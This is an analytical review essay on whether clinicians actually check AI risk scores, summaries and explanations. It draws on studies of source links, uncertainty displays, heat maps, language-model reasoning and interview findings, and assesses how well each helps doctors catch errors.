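Summaries are the easiest of these to check because each statement should match something in the record. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) describes three main kinds of error in its summaries: confused dates, invented values, and misread task statuses. A doctor with the source data on screen could spot an invented value at once, and the developers now supply that data with every summary.

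Clinicians cannot check a risk score itself against a source record. If a woman on a surgical ward has a score of 20%, her doctor can open the lactate result and confirm that it is high, but cannot look up the 20% in the same way, because the model calculated it from many values. Links on a risk dashboard therefore let clinicians check the score's inputs but not how the model combined them.

Omissions are harder to catch, because a doctor could open every link in an AI-drafted note, confirm each statement, and still miss a symptom that the scribe left out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited 565 notes that three commercial AI scribes had drafted from medical consultations. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors they found, and between 54% and 86% of errors in other published audits.

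### From noticing a link to changing a decision

A link can improve a decision only if the clinician notices it, opens it, judges whether the source supports the claim, and acts on that judgement. Each step can reduce the number of decisions that links improve. Suppose faulty data have distorted the scores of 100 patients. Clinicians might notice the link for 80 of them, open it for 40, recognise the fault for 30, and correct their decision for 24.

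Time limits the second step. If a nurse is responsible for 28 patients, each score has three links, and each link takes 15 seconds to open and read, checking every link takes 21 minutes a round. Nearly all of those checks would find nothing wrong. Staff will sensibly open only some of the links, so the benefit depends on whether they open the ones that would reveal a problem.

The third step can fail even when the source is genuine. The woman's lactate result may date from her operation three days earlier, with no newer sample available. The link labelled "new confusion" may open a nurse's note saying that the family had seen no new confusion. A cited trial may have excluded everyone over 65. In each case, a clinician who glanced at the source would find the expected words, and would have to read it carefully to see that it does not support the claim.

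The result of checking a note against its evidence also depends on how strictly the reviewer judges. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, language models checked suspected errors in the notes. Changing only the review instruction, with the same model and evidence, raised the share of suspected errors that the model confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Clinicians may judge more consistently than language models, but hospitals rarely specify how closely a source must match a statement, and two careful doctors could reasonably disagree. The review by Jackson and colleagues found that clinicians often could not reliably distinguish correct AI recommendations from incorrect ones.

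A clinician who finds a fault still has to decide what to do about the score. If the lactate is three days old, the woman's true risk might be 17% or 8%, and her ward acts only if the risk is at least 15%. Unless the dashboard can recalculate the score without the old lactate, her doctor has to guess how much it contributed to the 20% score.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Among other conditions, the software must enable professionals to independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that its maker does not intend them to rely primarily on those recommendations. Because this condition concerns what the software allows and what its maker intends, a product could meet it even if nobody on a ward ever opened a source. The condition rests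 on the assumption that professionals who can review the basis will do so, and that they will recognise a poor one.

### AICare and the patient's own results

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested AICare, a dashboard that lets clinicians follow a risk score back to the patient's results. It plots the patient's predicted risk at each visit. Pointing at a visit shows the exact risk and the main test results from that day. Selecting a risk factor from a list draws its history over the risk curve. A language model adds a short written interpretation. Kidney specialists use AICare to predict death within a year among patients on dialysis, and obstetricians use it to predict premature birth in multiple pregnancies.

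Sixteen participants, mostly doctors but also nurses and medical students, each assessed ten real past cases. They used AICare for five cases and a static summary of the same kind of patient data for the other five, and about half started with AICare. For each case they placed the risk in one of four bands, and the researchers counted an assessment as correct if it fell on the right side of 50%.

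| Measure | Participants analysed | With AICare | With static summary | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct assessments | 8 | 72.5% | 62.5% | 0.619 |
| Time per case | 12 | 118 seconds | 113 seconds | 0.774 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 16 | 3.71 | 3.29 | 0.018 |
| Mental workload (0 to 100) | 16 | 41.6 | 47.5 | 0.023 |

Participants made 29 correct assessments out of 40 with AICare and 25 out of 40 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They became more confident, but there is no clear evidence that they became more accurate. The extra confidence may have been justified, since the true gain in accuracy could be 10 percentage points or more, but a sample of eight people judging five cases each is too small to tell.

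Zhu and colleagues attribute the confidence to checking, and participants did describe comparing the AI's reasoning with their own. But unlike the static summary, AICare included a prediction, a chart, a ranked list of factors and a written interpretation, any of which could have made participants more confident. The researchers deliberately included cases where the model was wrong, but they report accuracy only for all cases together, so the results do not show whether participants caught those errors.

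Screen recordings show that senior clinicians used the interactive features more often than junior ones. They pointed at the risk curve an average of 2.13 times, against 0.60 for juniors, and moved between a patient's history and current results 1.69 times, against 0.40. Seniors took longer per case with AICare than without it (132 seconds against 114), while juniors were faster with it (75 against 111). Zhu and colleagues conclude that experts were testing the model's logic while novices used it to organise their thinking.

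The accuracy results are consistent with that concern. Seniors' accuracy rose from 56% to 80%, while juniors' fell from 73% to 60%. However, neither change was statistically significant, and the juniors' fall was from 11 correct assessments to 9 among three people. The grouping is also uncertain. Zhu and colleagues define juniors as having five years' experience or less, but their list of participants shows only one such person at the hospital where they measured accuracy. Seniors could also have improved without any checking, because the model alone reportedly got 80% of the cases right and copying it would have given them the same figure.

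The interviews contain better evidence that tracing a statement to its source data can work. One chief physician noticed that the written interpretation listed a digestive disease as a cause although the recorded value for that disease was zero. She could reject the statement because she had the data that contradicted it. An obstetrician questioned how the system filled in missing values. AICare's developers filled them in partly by carrying the last available result forward, which can make an old result look current. After the study, Zhu and colleagues recommended that future systems visually link each statement in the text to the data behind it.

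To test the links, researchers could show all clinicians the same risk scores and randomly assign who can open the sources behind them. Most cases would need to be free of errors, while some would need a known error in the record and others a model error that the sources could not reveal. The researchers could then measure how often clinicians opened the links and whether they corrected the faulty cases without wasting too much time on the others.

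### Checking generated summaries

Checking an AI-generated summary may take clinicians as long as doing the work unaided, and the same problem could arise with dashboards. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* reports a test with eight physicians, who each answered 19 questions about the heart failure history of the same eight patients. For some patients they had only the electronic record. For others they also had a generated summary, which they could check against the record if it seemed incomplete or unreliable.

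Physicians took 9.45 minutes per patient with the summary and 10.30 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 64 reviews, the study could have missed a real saving of a minute or two. The effect also varied between physicians and between patients, so some physicians may have trusted the summary while others went back to the record for most answers.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts on how well 24 patients were following their treatment. Each section of text appeared next to a chart of the data it described. The physicians changed only about 8% of the content but saved no time, because they still had to verify everything they would be responsible for. The paper calls this an accountability paradox.

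In the same paper, the pairing of charts and text scored 5.08 on a ten-point scale for how efficiently physicians could locate information. The paper presents this as a success, but 5.0 stood for the physicians' established practice, so the pairing did about the same. The pilot was also a weak test of catching errors, because the drafts were good and reviewers raised only one minor concern in 24 cases.

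A randomised pilot at Kyoto University Hospital, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, suggests that the problem is not limited to linked text. Seventeen eye doctors wrote discharge documents for six simulated patients, either from scratch or by editing AI drafts. Editing took about a minute less for each discharge summary (95% confidence interval from 151 seconds less to 32 seconds more) but longer for each referral. The trial did not test links, but it shows that an AI draft does not reliably save time when a doctor has to take responsibility for it.

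These results do not rule out a benefit from links, which could help doctors catch errors even if they do not save time. For example, a doctor might spend ten minutes on a patient with or without links, but notice a made-up drug allergy in the summary only with them. To measure this benefit, an experiment needs summaries with known errors and a comparison group that gets the same summaries without links. Otherwise, a short review time could mean either that the links made checking efficient or that the doctor did not check.

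### Research papers as a second opinion

A citation to published research serves a different purpose from a link to a laboratory result, because it helps a doctor judge whether the AI's advice makes medical sense. *Clinical Evidence Engine* (2021) noted that researchers studying decision support had rarely paid attention to the medical literature, although clinicians find scientific evidence easier to understand than complicated risk models.

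For *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems* (2023), Qian Yang of Cornell University and her colleagues first asked how doctors check each other's suggestions. According to Newswise's *AI tool gains doctors' trust by giving advice like a colleague*, nine doctors and three clinical librarians said in interviews that when doctors disagree, they look for relevant studies, then consider how good each study is and how closely it fits the patient.

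The team built a prototype that imitates this. One side of the screen shows the patient's history and test results, and the other shows the AI's suggested diagnosis or treatment, followed by relevant studies with short summaries. GPT-3, an early large language model, found and summarised the studies. Yang told Healio that the team made versions for neurology, psychiatry and palliative care (*AI offers medical advice to clinicians like a colleague*, 2023).

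Doctors who tried the prototype said the evidence was intuitive and easy to understand, and they preferred it to an explanation of how the AI worked. These interview responses show that doctors would welcome citations, but not that citations would calibrate their trust.

Whether cited evidence helps clinicians rely on AI appropriately could depend on which studies the tool chooses. Yang and colleagues designed their tool to show how robust and applicable a suggestion is "or the lack thereof", so it should also display research that counts against the AI's suggestion. Newswise and Healio describe a simpler version that points out research supporting the decision. The medical literature is so large that a search for supporting papers will usually find some, even for a poor suggestion. If a tool cited only those, its right and wrong advice would look equally well founded, and the citations would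 raise trust in both.

Doctors would also need to check the short summaries, because GPT-3 could misstate a result or leave out who took part in the study. A busy doctor will often read only the summary, and would then be using one AI's output to check another's while believing that she had consulted the research.

Citations can support a risk score less than they can support a treatment. Yang told Newswise that trial results and journal articles could help doctors understand whether the AI is likely to be right "for each specific case". But a trial showing that a drug works on average in patients like the woman on the surgical ward cannot show that her risk is 20% rather than 10%. A paper that tested the model at another hospital would be more relevant, but it would describe the model's overall accuracy, like the single figure in the ChatGPT trial, and that figure would be the same for every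 patient on the ward.

### Uncertainty displays that reduce checking

An experiment with lay people found that an uncertainty display can make them less likely to open links, though a dashboard designer might hope it would prompt clinicians to open them. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people in the United States eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from a language model. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could open the links in each answer or search the web before choosing between two options.

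One group saw no uncertainty information, and a second saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw individual words shaded according to the model's uncertainty about each. The fourth saw a diagram that broke the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each.

Links alone gave participants only weak protection against accepting wrong answers. The group that had links but no uncertainty display agreed with about half of the wrong answers and about 82% of the right ones.

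The diagram reduced how often participants checked the AI's answers. Those who saw it opened links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group shown no uncertainty information, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They also reported relying on the AI more often. One said that the tool had already summarised all the key information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without leaving the page.

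People who saw the uncertainty diagram checked less, but they seem mainly to have skipped web searches they did not need. They searched for 16% of right answers and 34% of wrong ones, and the second figure matches the overall search rate in the group not shown uncertainty. They also opened links more often for wrong answers than for right ones, but the paper's figures for link opening differ from one passage to another, so it is unclear how many useful clicks they gave up. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups, at 65% and 66%.

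The other two displays did not significantly reduce checking, although shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. No display significantly improved accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that this may be because language models are overconfident in their own answers and the questions were difficult. One participant who described checking carefully and felt very confident got half of the questions wrong.

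Clinicians would be better than the experiment's participants at judging what they found, and they would be checking a patient's record instead of the open web. But they also have less time, so they could be even more tempted to rely on a neat display of uncertainty instead of opening a source. A hospital that combines intervals with links should therefore measure how often staff open the links before and after it adds the intervals. Broken links had one benefit in the experiment, because some participants took them as a sign that the AI had made a mistake.

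### Quotations and the look of evidence

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI partners. In one part of the game, the human players agreed on an answer and then saw suggestions from two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation. The team could keep its answer, take one of the suggestions or give a new one. The researchers recorded 1,440 of these decisions. This two-step design resembles the one used to calculate RAIR and RSR.

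When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often. In one round, an AI that agreed with the players gave 95% confidence and another that disagreed gave 80%. The players chose the second AI's answer, which was right, because they trusted its citation more. Confidence scores were generally a poor guide, and teams that based a decision on them were right 52% of the time.

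The researchers also examined which of 57 features of the explanations predicted that a suggestion was correct and which predicted that the players would choose it. Signs that the AI had understood the question and reasoned coherently were the best predictors of a correct answer. The players were drawn to more superficial features, such as quotations and wording that resembled the question. The presence of quotations predicted the players' choice with 70% accuracy but was not among the six best predictors of a correct answer. Grounding in evidence was the only feature among the six best predictors of both correctness and the players' choice.

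A quotation is therefore persuasive whether or not it supports the answer. If a dashboard prints an extract from the notes beside every score, clinicians may read the extract as proof and never open the note. However, Gor and colleagues did not vary the explanations at random, and they acknowledge that an AI may have written better explanations for easier questions, which could account for part of the 12% difference.

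Checking an explanation was also much easier in the quiz than on a ward, because the clues came from a question the players had just heard and they could compare the two in seconds. Even so, the researchers attributed only 4.4% of revised answers to explanations, compared with 54.8% to agreement between the AIs.

### Doctors who had the evidence in front of them

Even clinicians who see the relevant evidence may fail to use it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) showed the evidence on the screen, so doctors did not have to find or open it. In their first experiment, 105 doctors treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 barely sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug, then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

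The labels were meaningless. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. A doctor who compared the results would have found that the drug worked equally well in both.

The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The researchers took 50, the difference between the two recovery rates, as the correct answer for both groups. The doctors' rating was therefore about right for the second group but too high for the first, which they had treated more often.

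The doctors' own decisions helped make the labels look accurate. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, compared with about 14 of the others, only because more of the first group received the drug. A doctor who noticed only how many patients in each group got better would conclude that the AI had been right. Consistent with this, Vinas and colleagues found that among patients labelled barely sensitive, doctors who gave the drug more often also rated it more highly.

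In a second experiment, the drug did nothing for anyone. Doctors again generally followed the labels and failed to realise that the drug was useless.

The doctors rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, although its labels contained no information. Doctors who gave higher ratings did not follow the labels noticeably more than the others, so reported trust again did not predict behaviour.

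The doctors had good reason to believe the labels at first, because they knew nothing else about the patients and had no record to consult. Real patients' histories might have raised doubts sooner. But the task also had advantages that a ward lacks, since the doctors learned the result of every decision at once and saw 60 similar cases in a row. On a risk dashboard, outcomes arrive days later, mixed with those of other patients, and treatment changes them. Vinas and colleagues showed the results one patient at a time, so the doctors had to compare them from memory. A table of recoveries with and without the drug in each group would have shown the comparison directly. A dashboard could similarly link each score to the outcomes of earlier patients with similar scores, with treated and untreated patients shown separately.

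## Experiments on explanations of AI advice

Many risk dashboards list the reasons for a score without linking them to a source that a clinician can open. Researchers have tested such reasons on clinicians far more often than they have tested links. Explainability was one of the four most studied factors in the review by Jackson and colleagues. In the review's earlier version, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, whether the AI was correct and what clinicians already thought of AI had the most consistent effects. Explanations and clinical expertise had less consistent effects.

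These experiments are only indirect evidence about links to source records, because explanations and links expose different errors. A link lets clinicians check whether a value is wrong, while an explanation can show that the model gives far too much weight to a correct one. So clinicians who miss errors despite an explanation might still catch other errors with a link. The results about clinicians' behaviour are more likely to apply to links too, because both additions help only if clinicians use them, and both can make bad advice look well founded.

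### Heat maps that pointed to the wrong place

The team that later tested selective prediction published an early large trial in JAMA in 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or COPD. An AI rated each condition, and about half of the participants also saw a heat map of the chest X-ray areas it had used.

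Each participant judged two cases without AI and then six with it. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a US government summary, three of the six AI-assisted cases used a deliberately biased model. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density.

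The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, gives the change in diagnostic accuracy from the 73% that clinicians achieved without AI:

| Model | No explanation (231 clinicians) | Heat map (226 clinicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat map added 1.5 points with the standard model and 2.2 points with the biased one. If it had helped clinicians recognise the bias, the gain with the biased model should have been much larger, because they could have recovered up to 11.3 points by ignoring the advice.

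Sarah Jabbour, the first author, told The Hospitalist that the team had made the faults in the heat maps obvious and had expected participants to notice them. One possible reason they didn't is that a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output but not how. A clinician who sees a bright patch over the ribs has to infer that the model is treating old age as a sign of pneumonia. Even then, the clinician has to make the diagnosis, because an 80-year-old may have pneumonia even if the model predicted it for a bad reason.

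### Safe and unsafe doses in intensive care

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) watched 38 doctors work in a simulated intensive care room at Imperial College London, with a mannequin, a patient chart and a nurse played by a researcher. For each of six patients with sepsis, the doctor chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw an AI recommendation, and then chose again. The researchers had invented the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe, with doses far too high or too low.

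The AI screen also showed four explanations: how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, its predicted effect on the risk of death, the five most influential pieces of patient data, and the three past cases that had most influenced the model.

The doctors were asked whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They said they would stop 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. The abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but unlike the 29%, that figure also counts doctors who asked for senior help. Even with the lower figure, these doctors clearly distinguished unsafe advice from safe advice.

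The explanations may have done little to help the doctors stop unsafe doses. The doctors had just chosen their own doses, so an extreme recommendation would have stood out. All of them saw the explanations, so there is no comparison group to show how many unsafe doses they would have stopped without explanations.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed data from eye-tracking glasses, which were usable for 19 of the 38 doctors. The doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations against 704 when it was safe. Fixations on the explanations were about a quarter higher with unsafe advice, averaging 94 against 75, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers acknowledge that they had too few participants to detect one.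 They say the result calls into question using explanations to protect against unsafe AI, but the comparison is too small to support that conclusion.

The doctors' opinions of the explanations poorly predicted where they looked. They rated the three past cases least useful, at 1.4 out of 4, but that panel drew the most attention relative to its size on the screen. They may have looked at it so much because it was hard to interpret.

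In the result most relevant to links, the doctors did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the patient after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one, although all three were in the room. They had studied this information minutes earlier, so they may not have needed to look again. A clinician who sees a dashboard score before examining the patient would have more to gain from checking the patient's data.

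### Ten people estimating the age of a fetus

Average results can hide large differences between individual clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetrics registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. The participants judged 65 images without AI, 65 with the AI's estimate, and 65 with the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between stages. The explanation matched parts of the image to parts of earlier scans of fetuses of known age.

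The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when participants saw the AI's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw the explanation. The second drop could easily be due to chance. Everyone completed the stages in the same order, so practice could also have contributed to the improvement.

With the explanation, error fell for six of the ten participants, by up to 7.1 days, and rose for four, by up to 4.6 days. One participant whose error fell by 7.1 days had agreed with the AI on 49% of images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterwards. Another participant's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. They said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

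For these two people, the explanations seem mainly to have changed how often they followed the AI. The AI's average error was only 9.4 days, so following it more often would usually have reduced a participant's error, whether or not they could recognise its mistakes. This does not explain every improvement, because another participant improved by 7.1 days while agreeing with the AI only slightly more often.

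Nicolson and colleagues measured appropriate reliance using a method suited to numerical estimates. They counted a response as appropriate if the participant moved towards the AI's estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own, or did not move towards it when it was further away. The share of appropriate responses rose from 65.8% to 69.2% with explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant. The method doesn't require classifying each estimate as right or wrong, but it does require a known true value, which doesn't exist for a patient's risk of deterioration.

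Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to make fewer errors with them. In the intensive care study, by contrast, participants' opinions of the explanations did not match the attention they paid to them. But participants gave their opinions afterwards, and nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit. A hospital therefore could not use such information to decide who should see explanations.

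*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study with similar average results, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The second increase was not statistically significant.

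### Radiologists who read a language model's reasoning

Language models can produce written explanations, which are easier to compare with a case than a coloured patch. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested such explanations with 101 radiologists in the United States. Each diagnosed 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz. One group worked without AI, and three saw answers from GPT-4 (first released in 2023) in different formats.

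| What GPT-4 gave | Cases it got right | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 15 of 20 | 81–90% | 25–31% | +5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 13 of 20 (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% | +2.5 points |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 91–94% | 30% | +12.2 points |

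The ranges appear because the researchers separated answers with correct explanations from those with faulty ones. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. The group that saw the reasoning also did 7.2 points better than the group that saw only a diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct its errors. The reasoning may have helped more than the list of five diagnoses did, although GPT-4 was wrong about different cases in each format. The results show no sign that it helped more than a plain diagnosis. Radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses when they saw the reasoning and between 25% and 31% when they saw only the diagnosis.

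The radiologists also don't seem to have judged diagnoses by the quality of the reasoning. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it in 94.0% of cases where the reasoning was faulty and 90.8% where it was correct. This was harmless, but radiologists who were testing each step should have hesitated more when the reasoning was faulty.

Part of the 7.2-point advantage probably came from GPT-4 getting one more of the 20 cases right when it had to reason step by step. That case could add up to 5 points to the score of a radiologist who followed the advice. Radiologists who saw the reasoning also followed correct diagnoses somewhat more often. The reasoning still had an advantage over the plain diagnosis after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's answers and explanations were correct.

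The researchers also compared the formats using only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy was 94% with the reasoning and 90% with the plain diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant effect. The reported percentages are consistent with a total of eight cases. Accuracy was so high that GPT-4 was probably right in nearly all of them, so this comparison reveals little about whether the reasoning helps people catch its errors.

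When the AI's advice was wrong, doctors did worst with the list of five. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of anything else. Similarly, the Japanese doctors in the study by Sakamoto and colleagues assumed that a list of ten included the right disease. Conformal prediction sets could have the same effect.

### More information about the tool

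A dashboard can also offer general information about how its model works. Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, surveying 420 family and internal medicine doctors in the United States in 2023 and early 2024. They used a sequential multiple assignment randomised trial (SMART), which presents a case in stages and randomly assigns each doctor to a version at every stage. The versions differed in the decision to be made, how much the doctors were told about a fictitious AI tool called MedAssist, and what the tool recommended.

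Doctors who received more information were no more confident in their decisions and did not rate the tool as more helpful to the patient. Their trust in it and willingness to use it did not change significantly either. In exploratory analyses, doctors deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant reported less trust in the tool and more reliance on their own judgement than those deciding whether to refer a patient for an assessment of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

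The doctors rated an imaginary tool, and only a small share of those invited replied. The survey did not measure whether anyone rejected bad advice. Unchanged ratings are not necessarily a failure, because information about a tool should raise trust only if the tool is trustworthy. Neither general information nor a single accuracy figure can show doctors which recommendation to doubt.

Showing clinicians the reasons for an individual score does seem to change the ratings they give. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026) comes closest to a ward dashboard because its model predicts clinical deterioration. It compared three kinds of explanation: the contribution of each feature, the changes that would alter the prediction, and simple rules. All three increased clinicians' trust in the model and their understanding of it.

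In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave 121 clinicians an AI with one of three kinds of supporting information. The clinicians were more accurate with the AI than with a standard checklist of symptoms, though they reported trusting it less. Because the AI's prediction was correct in every case, agreeing with it more often would have produced the same improvement, so the experiment cannot show whether clinicians rely on the AI only when it is right.

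### When a reason exposes an error

Explanations may help only when they make the error visible, which would reconcile these results. But the JAMA trial shows that visibility is not enough, because clinicians still followed the biased model when heat maps highlighted irrelevant areas. A reason is easier to use if it contains a claim that the reader can compare with a known fact, which a heat map over the ribs does not contain. The physician who tested AICare, for example, could reject its statement about digestive disease because the recorded value was zero.

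Clinicians' expertise does not consistently explain these results. In the radiology study, specialists diagnosing cases in their own field also did better with the AI's reasoning than without AI. Experience did not predict which sonographers would benefit, although none of them had training in judging age by eye. Senior intensive care doctors stopped 83% of unsafe doses and junior ones 79%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nicolson and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which explanations helped non-specialists but not specialists. Expertise may therefore matter mainly for judging the advice itself, and experts who can already do that may need explanations less.

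The third possibility is that tasks differ in how easily people can check an answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that for most tasks no explanation makes verification easy. For example, anyone can check a proposed route through a maze by tracing it to the exit, even if finding a route is hard. But a resemblance between part of a fetus's skull and another scan doesn't let anyone confirm in the same way that the fetus is 30 weeks old.

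This theory fits the evidence best. The intensive care doctors could compare an extreme dose with their own, so they caught most errors, apparently without needing the explanations. The clinicians in the JAMA trial had no quick way to confirm a diagnosis, and unaided they got about a quarter of diagnoses wrong. The radiologists could compare GPT-4's reasoning with the images, but this required the same skill as making the diagnosis. That may be why the reasoning did not help them reject more errors than a plain answer did.

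However, the theory is hard to disprove unless researchers measure in advance how easily people can check each answer. Otherwise, whenever an explanation fails to help, they can say the task was too hard to check. The studies also differ in their participants, AI systems and kinds of error, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of checking.

The theory implies that the wording of a reason matters on a ward dashboard. "High lactate" gives a nurse little to check, but she can compare "Lactate 4.8, sampled at 06:10" with the laboratory record, and a link to the result would let her do so in seconds.

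## What clinicians say in interviews and surveys

In interviews, clinicians often ask where the numbers behind a score came from, sometimes more insistently than they ask how uncertain the score is. They also say they would have little time to read such details.

### Why a score is uncertain

Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2021), in *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, interviewed five critical care clinicians, including heart specialists, at a children's hospital about a model, not yet in use, that continuously estimates the risk of cardiac arrest within the next ten minutes. The clinicians' trust stayed low whatever the size of the uncertainty, although the researchers had expected it to vary. All five wanted to know which data had caused the uncertainty. Four said they would give the model less weight if they knew of a problem with the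 data, such as a sensor lead that had fallen off the patient.

Unlike an ordinary interval, a message such as "no heart rate since 05:40" would give them this information, and a nurse could act on it by reattaching the lead.

The clinicians also said they would always reassess a patient whose score was rising, however uncertain the score was. If so, an uncertainty interval would not affect that decision, and random fluctuations in the score would sometimes lead them to reassess patients unnecessarily.

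Harrigan and colleagues suggest that a trustworthy model is uncertain when the clinician is. Clinicians may well prefer such a model, but one that also flagged uncertainty when they had no doubts would help them more. In the blood cell study, some experts became more confident in a wrong answer because the areas that made the AI uncertain were the same ones they had doubts about.

What clinicians want to see also depends on why the AI is uncertain. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians about AI that would prescribe drugs on its own and pass doubtful cases to a person. When the evidence did not clearly favour one treatment, respondents preferred a summary of the competing options. When the AI had seen too few similar patients, they leaned towards seeing no recommendation. The system was hypothetical and most respondents opposed it, with no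 more than 5% supporting AI writing new prescriptions without a clinician's approval. Showing no recommendation could also be harmful, as clinicians in the respiratory failure experiment missed more treatments when the AI abstained than when they had no AI.

Most systems in use don't offer such distinctions. In *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Gray, Page and colleagues reviewed 130 systems that were in clinical use, tested in practice or publicly available. Ninety expressed some uncertainty, but 68 of those gave only a probability, such as a 70% risk, without showing how far off it might be.

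### How psychologists read uncertainty plots

Interviews are a good way to find out whether clinicians misread a display, especially if they think aloud while using it. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) watched five psychologists at a Danish online clinic use an AI on four fictitious patients. The AI estimated how likely each patient was to need treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. It ran 100 times with small random changes and displayed the resulting probabilities as a violin plot, a shape that is thickest where most of the results fall. The shape's position on the probability scale shows the estimate, and its length along that scale shows how much the estimate varies.

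The researchers had defined "confidence" as the probability and "uncertainty" as the width of the plotted shape, but the psychologists kept confusing the two words. They understood the plots better than the terms. One, for example, saw that a wide shape meant the AI was "unsure". Designers may therefore do better to label the plot in everyday language than to teach clinicians these terms.

One psychologist said that the probability would not really matter, only whether the plots overlapped too much. Taken literally, that rule would be a mistake. If the AI put depression at 55% and social phobia at 40%, both with narrow plots, the plots would not overlap, but by the AI's estimate 45% of such patients would still need something other than treatment for depression. The same psychologist also said, more sensibly, that a probability of 70% might be enough if there was little uncertainty.

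Another display, a bar chart, caused trouble because it put the patient's questionnaire scores on one axis although the questionnaires had different maximum scores. A bar could look alarmingly long only because its questionnaire had a higher maximum. An experiment that measured only final decisions could easily have missed this problem.

Kelly and colleagues describe four stages in how the psychologists formed trust in the AI: they considered what it could do for them, tried to make sense of its reasoning, weighed the risk of relying on it, and decided when they would use it. The researchers say this sequence emerged without the interview imposing it. But the interview moved from attitudes to AI to using the system, and then to a detailed discussion of trust, so the order of the questions could have produced much of the sequence.

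The limits the psychologists set at the last stage are more informative. The psychologists would let the AI send clear cases straight to an interview, but not reject a patient or make a diagnosis. All five wanted the patients' own written descriptions, which the AI had not used. One explained that the scores could indicate a clear case of depression while the patient's description showed that they were applying for the wrong treatment. A narrow plot would not reveal this, because it reflects only the data the AI received.

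The fourth patient had low scores on every questionnaire but had answered yes to a question about having a phobia. Several psychologists noticed that answer only after the AI had predicted a specific phobia and listed the answer as a reason. It is encouraging that the explanation led them back to the source data, but nobody measured how often this happened or whether it led to better choices.

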